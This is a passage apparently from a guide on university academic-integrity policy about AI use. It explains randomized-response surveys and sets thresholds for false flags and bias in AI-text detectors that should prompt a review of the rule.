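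An anonymous survey can estimate how many people break a rule without identifying any of them. In one old technique, each student privately flips a coin. Students who get heads answer "yes" whatever they did, and those who get tails answer truthfully whether they broke the rule. Nobody can tell what an individual "yes" means. If p is the share who broke the rule, the expected share of "yes" answers is:

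**0.5 + p/2**

If 62% answer "yes," then p is 24%. The privacy makes this estimate less precise. With 400 students, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, roughly twice that of a direct question. A university that expects only 2% or 3% of students to break a rule would need thousands of answers.

The survey, the case files and a regular test of the detector can provide the triggers for reopening a rule. The numbers here are only starting points:

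| Measurement | Result that should reopen the rule | What probably needs changing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags on 300 essays written under supervision | Seven or more, if the university assumed a 1% rate | Use of the detector |
| The same test for students writing in a second language | A clearly higher rate than for other students | Use of the detector, and any open cases based on it |
| Share of AI text caught, using samples from current models | A fall from 80% to below 60% | The detector, or reliance on detection |
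| Share of accusations that end in dismissal | More than one in five | The evidence required before an accusation |
| Time taken to clear a student | More than six weeks | Staffing, and the practice of withholding results |
| Estimated AI use compared with AI use disclosed | Use at least five times as common as disclosure | The form, the penalty for disclosing, or the rule itself |
| Appeals that succeed because the university broke its own procedure | Even one | The procedure |

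The figure is seven because a detector with a true error rate of 1% would wrongly flag three essays in 300 on average, and seven or more only about 3% of the time. Zero wrong flags would suggest a rate below about 1%, but confirming the rate of 1 in 10,000 that Pangram reports would take about 30,000 essays.

If testing a check produces a bad result, the university should also pause any penalty that depends on that check while it investigates. Suppose the test in November finds that the detector wrongly flags one in 20 essays by students writing in a second language. If the committee doesn't meet until February, instructors could use the same detector on a whole set of final essays before anyone has the authority to stop them.
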